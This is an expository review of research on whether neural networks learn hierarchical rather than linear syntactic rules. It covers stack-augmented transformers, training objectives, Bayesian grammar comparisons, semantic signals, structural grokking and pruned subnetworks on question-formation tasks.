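A stack is a store that gives access only to the item added most recently. Pushing adds an item on top, popping removes the top item, and reading returns the top item. Stacks suit nested phrases. When a parser reaches "who" in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", it can leave the unfinished main clause on the stack and push the relative clause on top. When the relative clause ends, the parser pops it and can then complete the main clause with "does move".

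An ordinary stack either pushes or it doesn't, which is a problem for neural networks, since they learn by making small adjustments. A differentiable stack takes actions by degrees. In the superposition stack, the network gives a probability to pushing, popping and leaving the stack alone. It works out all three resulting stacks and averages them:

$$V_t = p_{\text{push}}\,\text{push}(V_{t-1}, v_t) + p_{\text{keep}}\,V_{t-1} + p_{\text{pop}}\,\text{pop}(V_{t-1})$$

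$V_t$ is the stack after word $t$, and $v_t$ is the new item. Suppose each item is a single number, the stack has 0.8 on top and 0.2 beneath it, and the new item is 0.5. If the probabilities of pushing, keeping and popping are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new top is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

The nondeterministic stack follows every possible sequence of actions. Each sequence, or run, has its own stack, a top symbol and an internal state, and these determine how much weight its possible next actions receive. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its actions. The reading for state $q$ and top symbol $y$ is

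$$r_t[q, y] = \frac{\sum_{\pi \in \Pi_t(q, y)} \psi(\pi)\, v(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi \in \Pi_t} \psi(\pi)}$$

where $\psi(\pi)$ is the weight of run $\pi$ and $v(\pi)$ is the item on top of its stack. The upper sum covers the runs that end in state $q$ with symbol $y$ on top, and the lower one covers all runs up to word $t$. An efficient algorithm computes the sums without listing the runs. The superposition stack is essentially the special case with one state and one symbol, so the weight it gives to popping can't depend on what a particular run has on top.

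Following many runs lets the network track several parses of a sentence as it reads. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) argues that this is necessary because natural language is full of ambiguous syntax, which a stack committed to one parse can't handle. *Stack Attention* (2023) put both kinds of stack into transformers in place of ordinary attention. The nondeterministic version improved predictions on artificial languages with nested structure and on a standard corpus of English.

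In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) tested whether such stacks also produce a hierarchical preference. They gave small five-layer transformers one or two stack layers and trained them on the ambiguous data without parse trees. They also trained recurrent networks with stacks, but none learned the ordinary question task well enough for its preferences to be very informative.

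For each test sentence, they computed the probability that the network would produce the hierarchical rule's exact output, and the probability that it would produce the linear rule's. The averages of these scores show how often each output would appear if the network sampled its answers. The table gives means over five runs on the withheld questions.

| Transformer | Full sentence, hierarchical | Full sentence, linear | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear |
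|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.005 | 0.112 | 0.645 | 0.355 |
| One superposition stack | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Two superposition stacks | 0.161 | 0.222 | 0.697 | 0.303 |
| One nondeterministic stack | 0.318 | 0.018 | 0.732 | 0.268 |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 0.191 | 0.067 | 0.862 | 0.135 |

The ordinary transformer appears to favour the hierarchical rule by nearly two to one when only the first word of each question is scored, but the linear rule by more than twenty to one when the full sentence is scored. About 88% of its outputs match neither rule. It often starts with the main clause's auxiliary but almost never finishes the question correctly, so a high first-word score doesn't show that it has learned to move that auxiliary. The same doubt applies to the 2020 GRU that scored 0.78 on the first word, because its full-sentence accuracy was also close to zero.

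With one nondeterministic stack, the transformer produced the whole correct question 32% of the time and the whole question predicted by the linear rule 2% of the time. The 32% is a mean over five runs that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Earlier networks without trees typically scored 0% on whole correct questions. The tree network scored 69%, but it had the correct parse of the answer.

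The advantage doesn't extend to every task. On German questions, the same transformer always fronted the right verb but produced the whole correct question only 0.4% of the time. On a version of English question formation with the auxiliary "have", it produced the hierarchical output about as often as the linear one (14% and 13% of the time).

The transformer with a nondeterministic stack also preferred the linear rule on reinflection. In a version where the only verb to inflect is "do" ("Some newts by our yak do smile"), its full outputs were 42% hierarchical and 52% linear, a large improvement on the ordinary transformer's 15% and 85%. On the original 2020 task, where each verb has its own endings, the stack did not help. It followed the hierarchical rule 6% of the time and the linear rule 94%, compared with 8% and 91% for the ordinary transformer.

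## The training objective and the simplicity explanation

Petty and Frank trained their transformers only to produce the output sentence, and on question formation the models almost always followed the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues suspected that this was due to the training objective, not the transformer's design. An objective determines what a network has to predict and which mistakes count against it. Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights on ambiguous data, using five different objectives.

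### Which words enter the loss

Take the training pair "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." and "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Placed one after the other, with a marker between them that asks for a question, they make 21 tokens: ten for the statement and its full stop, one for the marker and ten for the question. Under language modelling, the network predicts every token from the ones before it. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, adds up all 21 predictions:

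$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token. Two of the other objectives include only the terms for the question's tokens, from $i = 12$ to $i = 21$.

| Objective | Network | Tokens that enter the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | One stack of layers that reads from left to right | All 21, from "my" to the question mark |
| Sequence-to-sequence | An encoder for the first 11 tokens and a separate decoder for the rest | The last 10, from "does" to the question mark |
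| Prefix language modelling | The same single stack as for language modelling | The last 10, from "does" to the question mark |

Only language modelling penalises a network for failing to expect "does" after "my walrus" in the statement.

The remaining two objectives require the network to produce only part of the question. In classification, the network receives the statement and chooses which of "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" should begin the question. In cloze completion, it receives the statement and the question, with a blank in the question wherever an auxiliary could stand. It must fill each blank with the right auxiliary or a symbol meaning that no auxiliary belongs there.

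### Results on five tasks

Two of the tasks, question formation and tense reinflection, are from 2020, and two more, German question formation and passivisation, come from a 2022 study by Aaron Mueller and colleagues. In passivisation, the network turns an active sentence into a passive one. For "The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", the hierarchical rule moves the object, "your orangutans", to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun, "yak". Ahuja and colleagues added a fifth task, simple agreement, which trains the network only on present-tense sentences. The test compares the probabilities the network gives to "swims" and "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks".

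Each network trained for 24 passes over the data (32 for simple agreement), and every experiment was run with five random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets was close to 100% with nearly every objective. A network that followed the linear rule would score 0% on the generalisation sets.

| Task | Language modelling, average on the generalisation set | Other objectives |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | About 76% | All lower |
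| German questions | About 100% | All lower |
| Passivisation | About 100% | Prefix language modelling also does well |
| Tense reinflection | About 75% | Sequence-to-sequence scores nearly as high |
| Simple agreement | About 100% | All lower |

The averages are about 75%, but scores varied widely between seeds. On every task, at least one language model reached 100% on the generalisation set, usually long after it had mastered the ordinary test, while others scored much lower. Apart from the two exceptions in the table, no model trained with another objective reached 100%. The scores for questions also count only the first word of the output, and DuSell and Cotterell's results show that a network can choose the right first word and still rarely finish the question correctly.

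Ahuja and colleagues suspect that German was easier than English because its training sentences are more varied. The German sentences contain both infinitives and past participles, whereas the English ones contain only infinitives.

The good sequence-to-sequence result on reinflection is probably misleading, because a network can get every main verb in this dataset right by making it agree with the first noun. To check for this, Ahuja and colleagues measured how closely each network's internal computation matched that of a tree-shaped network. The match improved throughout training for the language model but stayed low for the sequence-to-sequence model. They also trained simple classifiers to identify each word's category, such as singular noun, from the networks' final layer. The classifiers were 99% accurate on the language model and 50% accurate on the sequence-to-sequence model.

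This result also shows that factors other than the objective matter. Petty and Frank's transformers had the same objective, but on reinflection they made verbs agree with the most recent noun. They were smaller, and their training stopped early, so size or training time may affect which linear rule a network adopts.

The training objective also affects how recurrent networks generalise. Ahuja and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU, one of the recurrent designs from the 2020 experiments, on English question formation. It generalised hierarchically when trained with the language modelling objective but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. McCoy and colleagues had concluded from their sequence-to-sequence networks that human-like generalisation may require built-in tree structure. The GRU result weakens that conclusion, although it covers only one task.

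### Is it really the objective?

The comparison between language modelling and sequence-to-sequence training doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the sequence-to-sequence transformer has an encoder as well as a decoder, and 25 million parameters instead of 18 million. The comparison with classification has a different problem. Classification can't use the copy examples, and removing those hurt even the language models on questions.

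Ahuja and colleagues checked whether the network's dimensions explained the other objectives' weaker results. They varied the number of layers from 2 to 16, the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 32, and the embedding size from 64 to 1,024, changing one at a time. On English questions, no configuration of the other objectives matched the language model's 76%. The closest was prefix language modelling with 12 layers, which averaged 60% and reached 100% on three of its five seeds.

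That version of prefix language modelling is causal, so each word of the statement can draw only on earlier words, whereas in the original version it can also draw on later ones. The causal version is the best available control because it uses the same network as language modelling and differs only in whether the statement's words enter the loss. On German questions and passivisation, causal prefix models performed as well as language models in some settings, typically the deeper ones. The original, bidirectional version failed, as did the other objectives.

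Predicting the input therefore helps on English questions but isn't always necessary. On two of the tasks, using a single network that reads from left to right and continues with the output seems to be enough.

### The simplicity explanation

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting more words favours the hierarchical rule because a language model has to account for every word, and a grammar with phrases may be the simplest account of all of them together. "Front the first auxiliary" is simpler only as an account of one auxiliary.

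The idea goes back to Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*. They imagined an ideal learner that can represent grammars with and without phrases and has no initial preference for either kind. By Bayes' rule, the learner scores each grammar $G$ on data $D$ as

$$\log P(G \mid D) = \log P(G) + \log P(D \mid G) + \text{constant}$$

The first term, the prior, is higher for simpler grammars. The second, the likelihood, is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. Their sum gives the posterior, which ranks the grammars.

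Perfors and colleagues used sentences that adults spoke to Adam, one of the children whose recordings Legate and Yang had searched for deciding questions. They replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, and removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complex constructions. This left 21,671 sentences of 2,336 types, where a type is a sequence of categories. The grammar with phrases had the best posterior, even with only a few hours of conversation as data. It also generated correct questions with a relative clause in the subject, which the corpus did not contain and the best grammars without phrases did not generate.

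This is a reply to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus that doesn't depend on how many deciding questions a child hears. Every sentence is evidence about the whole grammar, which then determines how the rare cases work. But Perfors and colleagues assume that the learner can already represent phrases and can find the best of all possible grammars. Their grammars also describe questions directly instead of deriving them from statements, so they don't compare the two fronting rules themselves.

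### Four grammars compared

Ahuja and colleagues applied the same method to simple agreement, because a grammar for pairs of sentences would need a more complicated formalism. They wrote a context-free grammar for the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar for the linear one.

A context-free grammar builds phrases from other phrases, with rules of the form $A \to B\,C$. For example, one rule can define a sentence as a singular noun phrase followed by a singular verb phrase. A regular grammar produces a sentence from left to right, one word category at a time, with rules of the form $A \to b\,C$, which means writing $b$ and then continuing from state $C$. The state can record whether the latest noun was plural, which is all the linear rule needs. But a regular grammar can't define a phrase once and reuse it. It needs separate sets of states for "by the yaks" after the subject and after the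 object, because different words can follow in each position.

They included the two extreme grammars that Perfors and colleagues had used. The flat grammar lists every sentence type in the data, and the one-state grammar lets any category follow any other.

The prior treats a grammar as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log P(G) = \log P(v) + \sum_{k=1}^{v} \Big[ \log P(m_k) + \log P(q_k) + \sum_{i=1}^{m_k} \log P(r_{k,i}) \Big]$$

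Here $v$ is the number of symbols for phrases or states, $m_k$ is the number of rules for the $k$-th symbol, $q_k$ contains the probabilities of those rules, and $r_{k,i}$ is what the $i$-th rule produces. A count of $n$ symbols or rules has probability $2^{-n}$, so each additional symbol or rule halves the prior, even before its contents are specified.

The larger of the two datasets was built on grammars that each generate 180 sentence types, of which 120 fit both rules and were used for training. The grammars for the smaller dataset each generate 18 types and share 12. The table gives natural logarithms, so scores closer to zero are better.

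| Grammar | Prior (120 types) | Likelihood (120 types) | Posterior (120 types) | Prior (12 types) | Likelihood (12 types) | Posterior (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

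The flat grammar gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log-likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. No grammar can fit the types better, but listing them all makes the grammar very long.

On the larger dataset, the context-free grammar fits slightly worse than the regular one, by 639 − 616 = 23, because it spreads its probability differently over types that aren't in the data. But its prior is better by 619 − 367 = 252, for a net advantage of 229. The context-free grammar has 25 symbols and 38 rules, while the regular grammar has 41 and 63. The differences in these counts account for only (16 + 25) × ln 2, or about 28, of the 252. The rest comes from specifying the contents and probabilities of the regular grammar's extra rules.

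With only 12 types, a good description of the data improves a grammar's score much less. The one-state grammar fits worse than the context-free one by 87, but its prior is better by 118, so its overall score is better by 31. Perfors and colleagues also found that one-state grammars often score best on small corpora. The context-free grammar still scores better by 17 than the regular grammar that follows the linear rule. The one-state grammar is also technically regular, but it has no agreement rule.

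### What the transformers did

Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformer language models on 50,000 sentences from each dataset. With 120 types, the models chose the hierarchically correct main verb close to 100% of the time. They also did well when every verb in the sentence had to be right. Always agreeing with the first noun would have scored 33% on that measure, so the models weren't just following that rule. With 12 types, they chose the correct main verb about 50% of the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

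The posteriors predict this if a network generalises hierarchically only when the hierarchical grammar is the best of the four. The ranking also held across 49 combinations of settings for the prior. Because hand-written grammars may contain redundant rules, Ahuja and colleagues also ran an automatic search that merged symbols wherever this improved the posterior. On the larger dataset, the context-free grammar still scored better, but by 67 instead of 229, so much of the regular grammar's disadvantage came from how it was written.

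On the smaller dataset, the same search moves the shortened context-free grammar ahead of the one-state grammar, with a score of −155. But the shortened grammar no longer contains the hierarchical rule, and it generates sentences that fit either rule. It arguably matches the transformers' behaviour better than the one-state grammar, which wouldn't get agreement right even in the training sentences.

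But a correlation across two datasets is very weak evidence, and both datasets come from one artificial task. The larger dataset has ten times as many sentence types and includes relative clauses, so any theory in which varied data helps would predict the same outcome. Model depth also made a difference, which the posteriors can't explain because the grammars and their scores are the same at every depth. On the 12-type data, transformers with two layers followed the linear rule almost every time, while those with more than four layers showed no preference.

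The account also leaves much of the objective's effect unexplained. Sequence-to-sequence models and causal prefix models both have to produce a whole output sentence, and the loss covers exactly the same words. If having to account for whole sentences were enough, both should generalise hierarchically, but only the causal prefix models did so on German questions and passivisation.

Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, not that the networks contain anything like these grammars. Their experiments make it plausible that a hierarchical preference can come from a general preference for simplicity, but they don't establish that it does in transformers, let alone in large ones. Qin and colleagues, in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), caution that findings from such synthetic settings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

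### Training on meaning

Changing the data can have as large an effect as changing the objective. Children usually have some idea of what a sentence means when they hear it, whereas all the networks so far learned from words alone. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, added meanings to the question formation task. Besides copying statements and turning them into questions, their networks had to translate each statement into a logical formula. "The newt does sleep" becomes

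$$\text{Sleep}(\iota x.\,\text{Newt}(x))$$

where $\iota x.\,\text{Newt}(x)$ stands for "the $x$ that is a newt". The translations include sentences with a relative clause on the subject, whose questions the training data withhold. For "The newts who don't fly do see the yak", the formula is

$$\text{See}(\iota x.\,\text{Newt}(x) \wedge \neg\text{Fly}(x),\ \iota y.\,\text{Yak}(y))$$

The negation sign ($\neg$) is attached to "Fly", so to translate correctly, a network has to link "don't" to "fly" rather than to "see". Children don't receive formulas, and Yedetore and Kim describe the formulas they use as an upper bound on what a child could learn about a sentence's meaning from context.

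The first experiments used Petty and Frank's small sequence-to-sequence transformers, with ten runs per condition. Adding meanings raised the share of withheld questions in which the networks fronted the main auxiliary from 5% to 60%. That is a big increase, but 50% would mean no preference, and the networks seldom got the whole question right.

The effect was clearer in larger networks trained for longer. Sequence-to-sequence models trained without meanings stayed below 50% even after 100,000 steps, whereas those trained with meanings were mostly above 75% after 10,000. Language models tended towards the hierarchical rule even without meanings, but some runs had only a slight preference for it after 300,000 steps. With meanings, they reached a strong preference much sooner, and the runs differed much less. A network trained on the sequence-to-sequence objective can therefore generalise hierarchically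 if the data provide enough help.

### Why the formulas help

The position of the auxiliary's symbol in the formula does not explain why the formulas help. When the main auxiliary is negative, its negation sign comes first in the formula, just as the auxiliary comes first in the question, and this resemblance might have helped the networks. Yedetore and Kim removed negation and distinguished the auxiliaries by tense instead, so that "did" added "Past" to the formula and "does" added "Pres". The main verb's tense came near the start of the formula in one version and at the end in another. Both versions produced stronger hierarchical generalisation than training without meanings, after which six out of ten language models preferred the linear rule.

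They also replaced translation with other extra tasks.

| Extra task | Language models | Sequence-to-sequence models |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the statement into a formula | Strongly hierarchical, early and in nearly all runs | Mostly above 75% hierarchical |
| Copy the formula | No benefit | No benefit |
| Mark the main auxiliary | Hierarchical early, with little variation | Linear |
| Mark the main verb | No benefit | Linear |
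| Bracket every phrase | Often hierarchical, but with large variation | Linear |

Copying formulas exposes a network to nested structure and to the same amount of extra data, so neither is enough without the link between sentence and meaning. Bracketing every phrase gives the network the full structure of the sentence, yet it helped less than marking only the main auxiliary. Yedetore and Kim conclude that translation probably helps because it makes the network identify the main auxiliary. This explanation fits the language models well, but the sequence-to-sequence models benefited from translation and not from marking the main auxiliary, so the formulas must provide something more.

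If identifying the main auxiliary is what matters, its agreement with the subject may already provide a cue in ordinary question data. Yedetore and Kim removed this cue by taking all plural nouns and auxiliaries out of the data. This left the choice between the two fronting rules as ambiguous as before. Eight of ten language models trained without meanings then followed the linear rule on every test question from step 50,000 onwards. The other two fronted the main auxiliary 43% and 67% of the time at the end of training.

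The language modelling objective alone is therefore not enough to produce a hierarchical preference, even on a task where it had previously done so. This suggests that agreement leads the network to the main auxiliary, a more specific explanation than simplicity. The two explanations may be compatible. When nothing agrees, a grammar with phrases has less to explain, so its advantage over a linear one could shrink or disappear. The obvious test would be to compute the posteriors for question data with and without agreement, but nobody has done this. When Yedetore and Kim added formulas to the data that lacked agreement, the language models generalised hierarchically again.

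## Training time, random seed and competing rules inside a network

The language models that Ahuja and colleagues trained usually generalised hierarchically only late in training, and with some random seeds they never fully did. The rule a network appears to have learned therefore depends partly on its seed and on when training stops. To find out why, researchers in other experiments have tracked networks through training, changed the mix of training sentences and removed parts of the networks.

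### Generalisation after the loss levels off

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) first described the delay in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained language models from random weights on question formation and tense reinflection for 300,000 steps, or 24 passes over the data. The models had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers, with ten random seeds at each depth.

On questions, the training loss levelled off after about 10,000 steps. At eight examples per step, a network had by then been trained on at most 80,000 of the 100,000 training examples. Accuracy on the generalisation set kept rising for much longer. When accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off, which is where Petty and Frank had stopped training, average generalisation accuracy was under 40% on questions and under 50% on reinflection. By the end of training, it was almost 90% on questions and almost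 80% on reinflection. The same delay appeared on a third task, in which networks had to close nested brackets of 20 types in patterns that were absent from the training data.

Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. "Grokking" already referred to a similar delay in small networks that learn arithmetic, which first memorise their training examples and much later start to get new ones right. In structural grokking, the network can already handle new sentences of familiar types, and it later changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar types.

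Network depth also affected generalisation. Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy on the generalisation set ever passed 80%, which is a generous criterion because accuracy could later fall again. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. All depths reached about the same training loss, so the failures weren't due to poor optimisation.

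Murty and colleagues attribute earlier negative results to short training and unsuitable depths. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ahuja and colleagues also trained sequence-to-sequence models for 300,000 steps, at depths from 2 to 16 layers, and the models still failed on English questions. Long training isn't always necessary for a network to choose the right first word, either. DuSell and Cotterell trained transformers with only about 200,000 parameters and stopped once the models had converged. Their ordinary transformer favoured the main auxiliary as the first word, although it almost never finished the question correctly. Murty and colleagues' models may have the same weakness, which their scores for questions wouldn't show because they count only the first word.

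### Measuring tree-like computation

To find out what distinguishes the depths that succeed, Murty and colleagues used a measure of how tree-like a network's computation is, which they had introduced in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022). Ahuja and colleagues later used the same measure to question the sequence-to-sequence result on reinflection.

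In a network built around a tree, the representation of a phrase depends only on the words inside it. A transformer can mix in information from anywhere in the sentence. To find out how much it does so, Murty and colleagues compute the representation of each stretch of words twice, once in the full sentence and once with attention to the surrounding words blocked. For a sentence $S$ and a possible tree $T$, they add up the differences over all the phrases in the tree:

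$$\text{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} d(v_p^S, \tilde{v}_p)$$

Here $v_p^S$ is the representation of phrase $p$ in the sentence, $\tilde{v}_p$ is its representation in isolation, and $d$ is the cosine distance between them. SCI stands for span contextual invariance, although a lower value means that context makes less difference. A search then finds the tree $\hat{T}$ with the lowest total. The tree-structuredness score compares this tree with the average over random trees:

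$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{S \in D} \Big( \mathbb{E}_T\big[\text{SCI}(S,T)\big] - \text{SCI}(S,\hat{T}(S)) \Big)$$

where $D$ is the set of sentences. Take "My walrus sings", which has two possible trees, one that groups "my walrus" and one that groups "walrus sings". Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "my walrus" and 0.5 for "walrus sings". The single words contribute equally to both trees, and the whole sentence has no surrounding context, so only these two distances matter. The best tree groups "my walrus", and the score is the average of 0.1 and 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.2. Without the comparison to random trees, a network that ignored context altogether would look perfectly tree-like.

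The method can find a tree without correct parses, but Murty and colleagues used them in their 2022 experiments to choose the layer from which to block attention. That choice partly explains why the recovered trees often resemble correct ones. In those experiments, seven of eight transformer encoders became more tree-like during training. On two of the three tasks, the tree-likeness score predicted how well a network handled new combinations of familiar words better than ordinary accuracy did.

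In 2023, they compared tree-structuredness with two other measures that researchers had linked to grokking: the size of the network's weights and how concentrated its attention is. Both increased during training at every depth, and they were highest in the shallow networks, which never generalised hierarchically. Only tree-structuredness was highest at the depth that generalised best, on both tasks.

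This result is promising, but "predicts" is a strong word for it because the comparison covers only three depths on each of two tasks and doesn't establish whether the score can separate successful from unsuccessful seeds at the same depth. The shape of the tree was less informative than the score. During training, the trees moved closer to the correct ones in networks at all depths, including networks that failed. A network can therefore compute with roughly the right phrases and still front the wrong auxiliary.

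### Sentences that favour each rule

Qin and colleagues, in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trace both the delay and the differences between seeds to the training data. They distinguish centre-embedded sentences, where a relative clause interrupts the main clause ("My walrus who doesn't sing does move"), from right-branching ones, where any extra clause comes at the end ("My walrus does see the newt who doesn't sing"). In a right-branching sentence, a verb comes straight after its subject, so a network can predict the verb's form from the previous word. Centre-embedding puts a clause of varying length between them, so a network needs to track which subject goes with which verb.

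Only the sentences to be copied can be centre-embedded, so Qin and colleagues varied those sentences and kept the questions the same. They trained language models on each version of the data for 300,000 steps, with 50 random seeds per version.

| Sentences to copy | Result on the withheld questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Much weaker preference for the hierarchical rule |
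| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | Linear rule, with accuracy at 0% |
| All right-branching | Neither rule, with accuracy at about 25% |
| None | No seed learned the hierarchical rule |

There are four auxiliaries to choose from, so guessing would give 25%. A network trained without any clauses inside the subject doesn't seem to apply any rule to sentences that have one. With 1% of centre-embedded copies (500 sentences out of 50,000), the network consistently fronts the first auxiliary. So a few of these copies are enough to make the test sentences familiar, but it takes many more to bias the network towards the hierarchical rule.

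Agreement is probably a large part of why models learn the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and Kim's language models mostly followed the linear rule when trained on data without agreement, even though the copies still included centre-embedded sentences.

Reinflection gave similar results. Here both sentence types can appear in the task itself, as long as all the relevant nouns have the same number. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. At 50%, most runs did well on both. This is less conclusive than the result for questions, because a model that made the verb agree with the first noun would also score well.

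Qin and colleagues also compared two kinds of centre-embedding. In "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", both verbs belong to "keys". In "the keys that the bear uses are on the table", one subject and verb sit between another subject and its verb. If networks learn the hierarchical rule by keeping track of these nested pairs, the second kind should help more. But both kinds helped equally with questions, and the first kind helped more with reinflection. Centre-embedding clearly matters, but these results make it less certain that tracking nested pairs is the reason.

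### Runs that oscillate or disagree

On the original question data, which mix the two sentence types, every run scored 0% on the generalisation set soon after its training loss levelled off, meaning that it followed the linear rule. Scores then began to rise, but in many runs they swung widely, and some were still swinging at the end of training, when the learning rate was very low. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady throughout and were almost the same for every seed, so neither measure reflected these changes.

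To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change in accuracy from one test to the next, known as total variation:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1} \right|$$

$T$ is the set of tests and $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at test $t$. If accuracy climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 tests, the total variation is 1/150, or about 0.007. If it alternates between 20% and 80% from one test to the next, the total variation is 0.6.

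They then trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures of copies. In every mixture, all the stable runs ended at 100% or 0%. When nearly all the copies were of one type, most runs became stable and followed the rule that type favours. With a more even mixture, fewer runs became stable, and those that did could follow either rule. With 10% right-branching copies, for example, some stable runs were fully hierarchical and others fully linear, although only the random seed differed.

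In 2020, McCoy and colleagues found that first-word accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across copies of one recurrent architecture trained with different random seeds, which determined both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They reported one score per copy, so an intermediate score could come from a network that had settled on a mixed strategy or from one that was still shifting between rules when training stopped. Qin and colleagues' results make the second possibility worth taking seriously, although their networks were transformers trained on a different objective.

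An average over seeds can therefore describe a design's behaviour poorly. For example, Murty and colleagues' averages rise smoothly, but individual runs may switch back and forth between rules.

Qin and colleagues conclude that generalisation is delayed because the two parts of the training data compete. When one sentence type dominates, the network learns the corresponding rule without a long delay. They also argue that simplicity is an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show why networks learn the linear rule first, or why some never abandon it, if the hierarchical grammar is the simplest account of the data. This objection seems right, since a ranking of grammars doesn't describe how a network changes during training. Simplicity could still explain why many runs eventually arrive at the hierarchical rule.

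### Variety in the training sentences

A network can also fit its training data without adopting either rule. Qin and colleagues tested this by varying the number of sentence structures among the copies while keeping the total at 50,000. Two sentences have the same structure if they differ only in their words, as "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" do. The researchers counted a run as committed to a rule if its final accuracy on the withheld questions was above 95% or below 5%.

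| Different structures among centre-embedded copies | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training without a general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Stable training with the hierarchical rule |

When the copies all had one structure, the networks used the hierarchical rule on questions with the same or a similar structure. On very different structures, their accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. When the copies had five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a question was to them, and the networks had started to extend the rule, though not yet reliably.

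The same pattern appeared with data that favour the linear rule. Right-branching sentences allow little variety, so Qin and colleagues used copies that were 99% right-branching and changed the variety of the remaining 1%. Networks memorised structures when variety was low, were unstable when it was moderate and settled on the linear rule when it was high. Variety thus helps a network adopt a general rule, and the proportion of centre-embedded sentences affects which rule it adopts.

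Twelve sentence types may be too few for a network to settle on a rule, which is another possible explanation for why Ahuja and colleagues' networks generalised hierarchically with 120 types but not with 12. The two studies measure variety differently, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable.

### Two rules in one network

If a network can switch from one rule to the other, it may contain the means to apply both. Ahuja and colleagues looked for evidence of this by pruning trained transformers, which means removing some parts without changing the rest. Their transformers had six layers with eight attention heads each. An attention head collects information from other positions in the sentence, and different heads can collect different information.

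The pruning method attaches a gate to each of the 48 attention heads and keeps the network's original weights fixed. It trains only the gates, with a penalty for each one that stays open. An on-off switch can't be adjusted gradually, so during pruning each gate takes random values from a distribution that training can shift. By the end, every gate is fully open or fully closed, and a closed gate replaces its head's output with zero. The open heads and the rest of the network form a subnetwork.

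Ahuja and colleagues gave the gates three different targets. The first was to predict the first auxiliary well on the ambiguous training data, and the second was to do so on 100 examples from the generalisation set. The third was to do well on the training data and badly on those 100 examples:

$$\min_g \; L_{\text{train}}(g) - L_{\text{gen}}(g) + \lambda \lVert g \rVert_0$$

Here $g$ is the set of gates, $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{gen}}$ are the losses on the two kinds of data, $\lVert g \rVert_0$ is the number of open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried all three on a network that had trained for 15,000 steps and didn't yet generalise hierarchically.

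| Network | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|
| Full network | 30% |
| Pruned to do well on training data | 23% |
| Pruned to do well on disambiguating examples | 100% |
| Pruned to do well on training data and badly on disambiguating examples | 0% |

Pruning for the first target removed about 80% of the attention heads without hurting accuracy on ordinary questions. The last subnetwork also got every ordinary question right, and it behaved exactly as the linear rule would, always fronting the first auxiliary. The same network also contained a subnetwork that always fronted the main auxiliary.

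Ahuja and colleagues pruned the network every 1,000 steps to see when each subnetwork appeared. They could find the linear one from about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one from about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Apart from some early fluctuations, they could still find both until the end of training. The hierarchical subnetwork therefore formed quite early, and most of the delay came between then and the point when it dominated the network's output. Some runs may go back to the linear rule because its subnetwork is still there.

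Pruning might create the hierarchical behaviour it is supposed to reveal, because 48 gates allow about 281 trillion subnetworks and the search for the hierarchical one used answers from the test. Ahuja and colleagues checked this by pruning randomly initialised networks, and pruning failed for all three targets. That check is fairly easy to pass, since a random network can't form questions at all.

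Networks trained on data that rule out one of the two rules provide a better check. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the full network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, without swings in accuracy. They then tried 128 combinations of pruning settings and found no linear subnetwork. The lowest accuracy was 25%, the level of guessing. Adding 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule had the opposite effect, and pruning found no subnetwork that was accurate on both ordinary and withheld questions. If pruning could create either rule in any competent network, it should have done so here too, so the two subnetworks seem to exist because the original training data are ambiguous.

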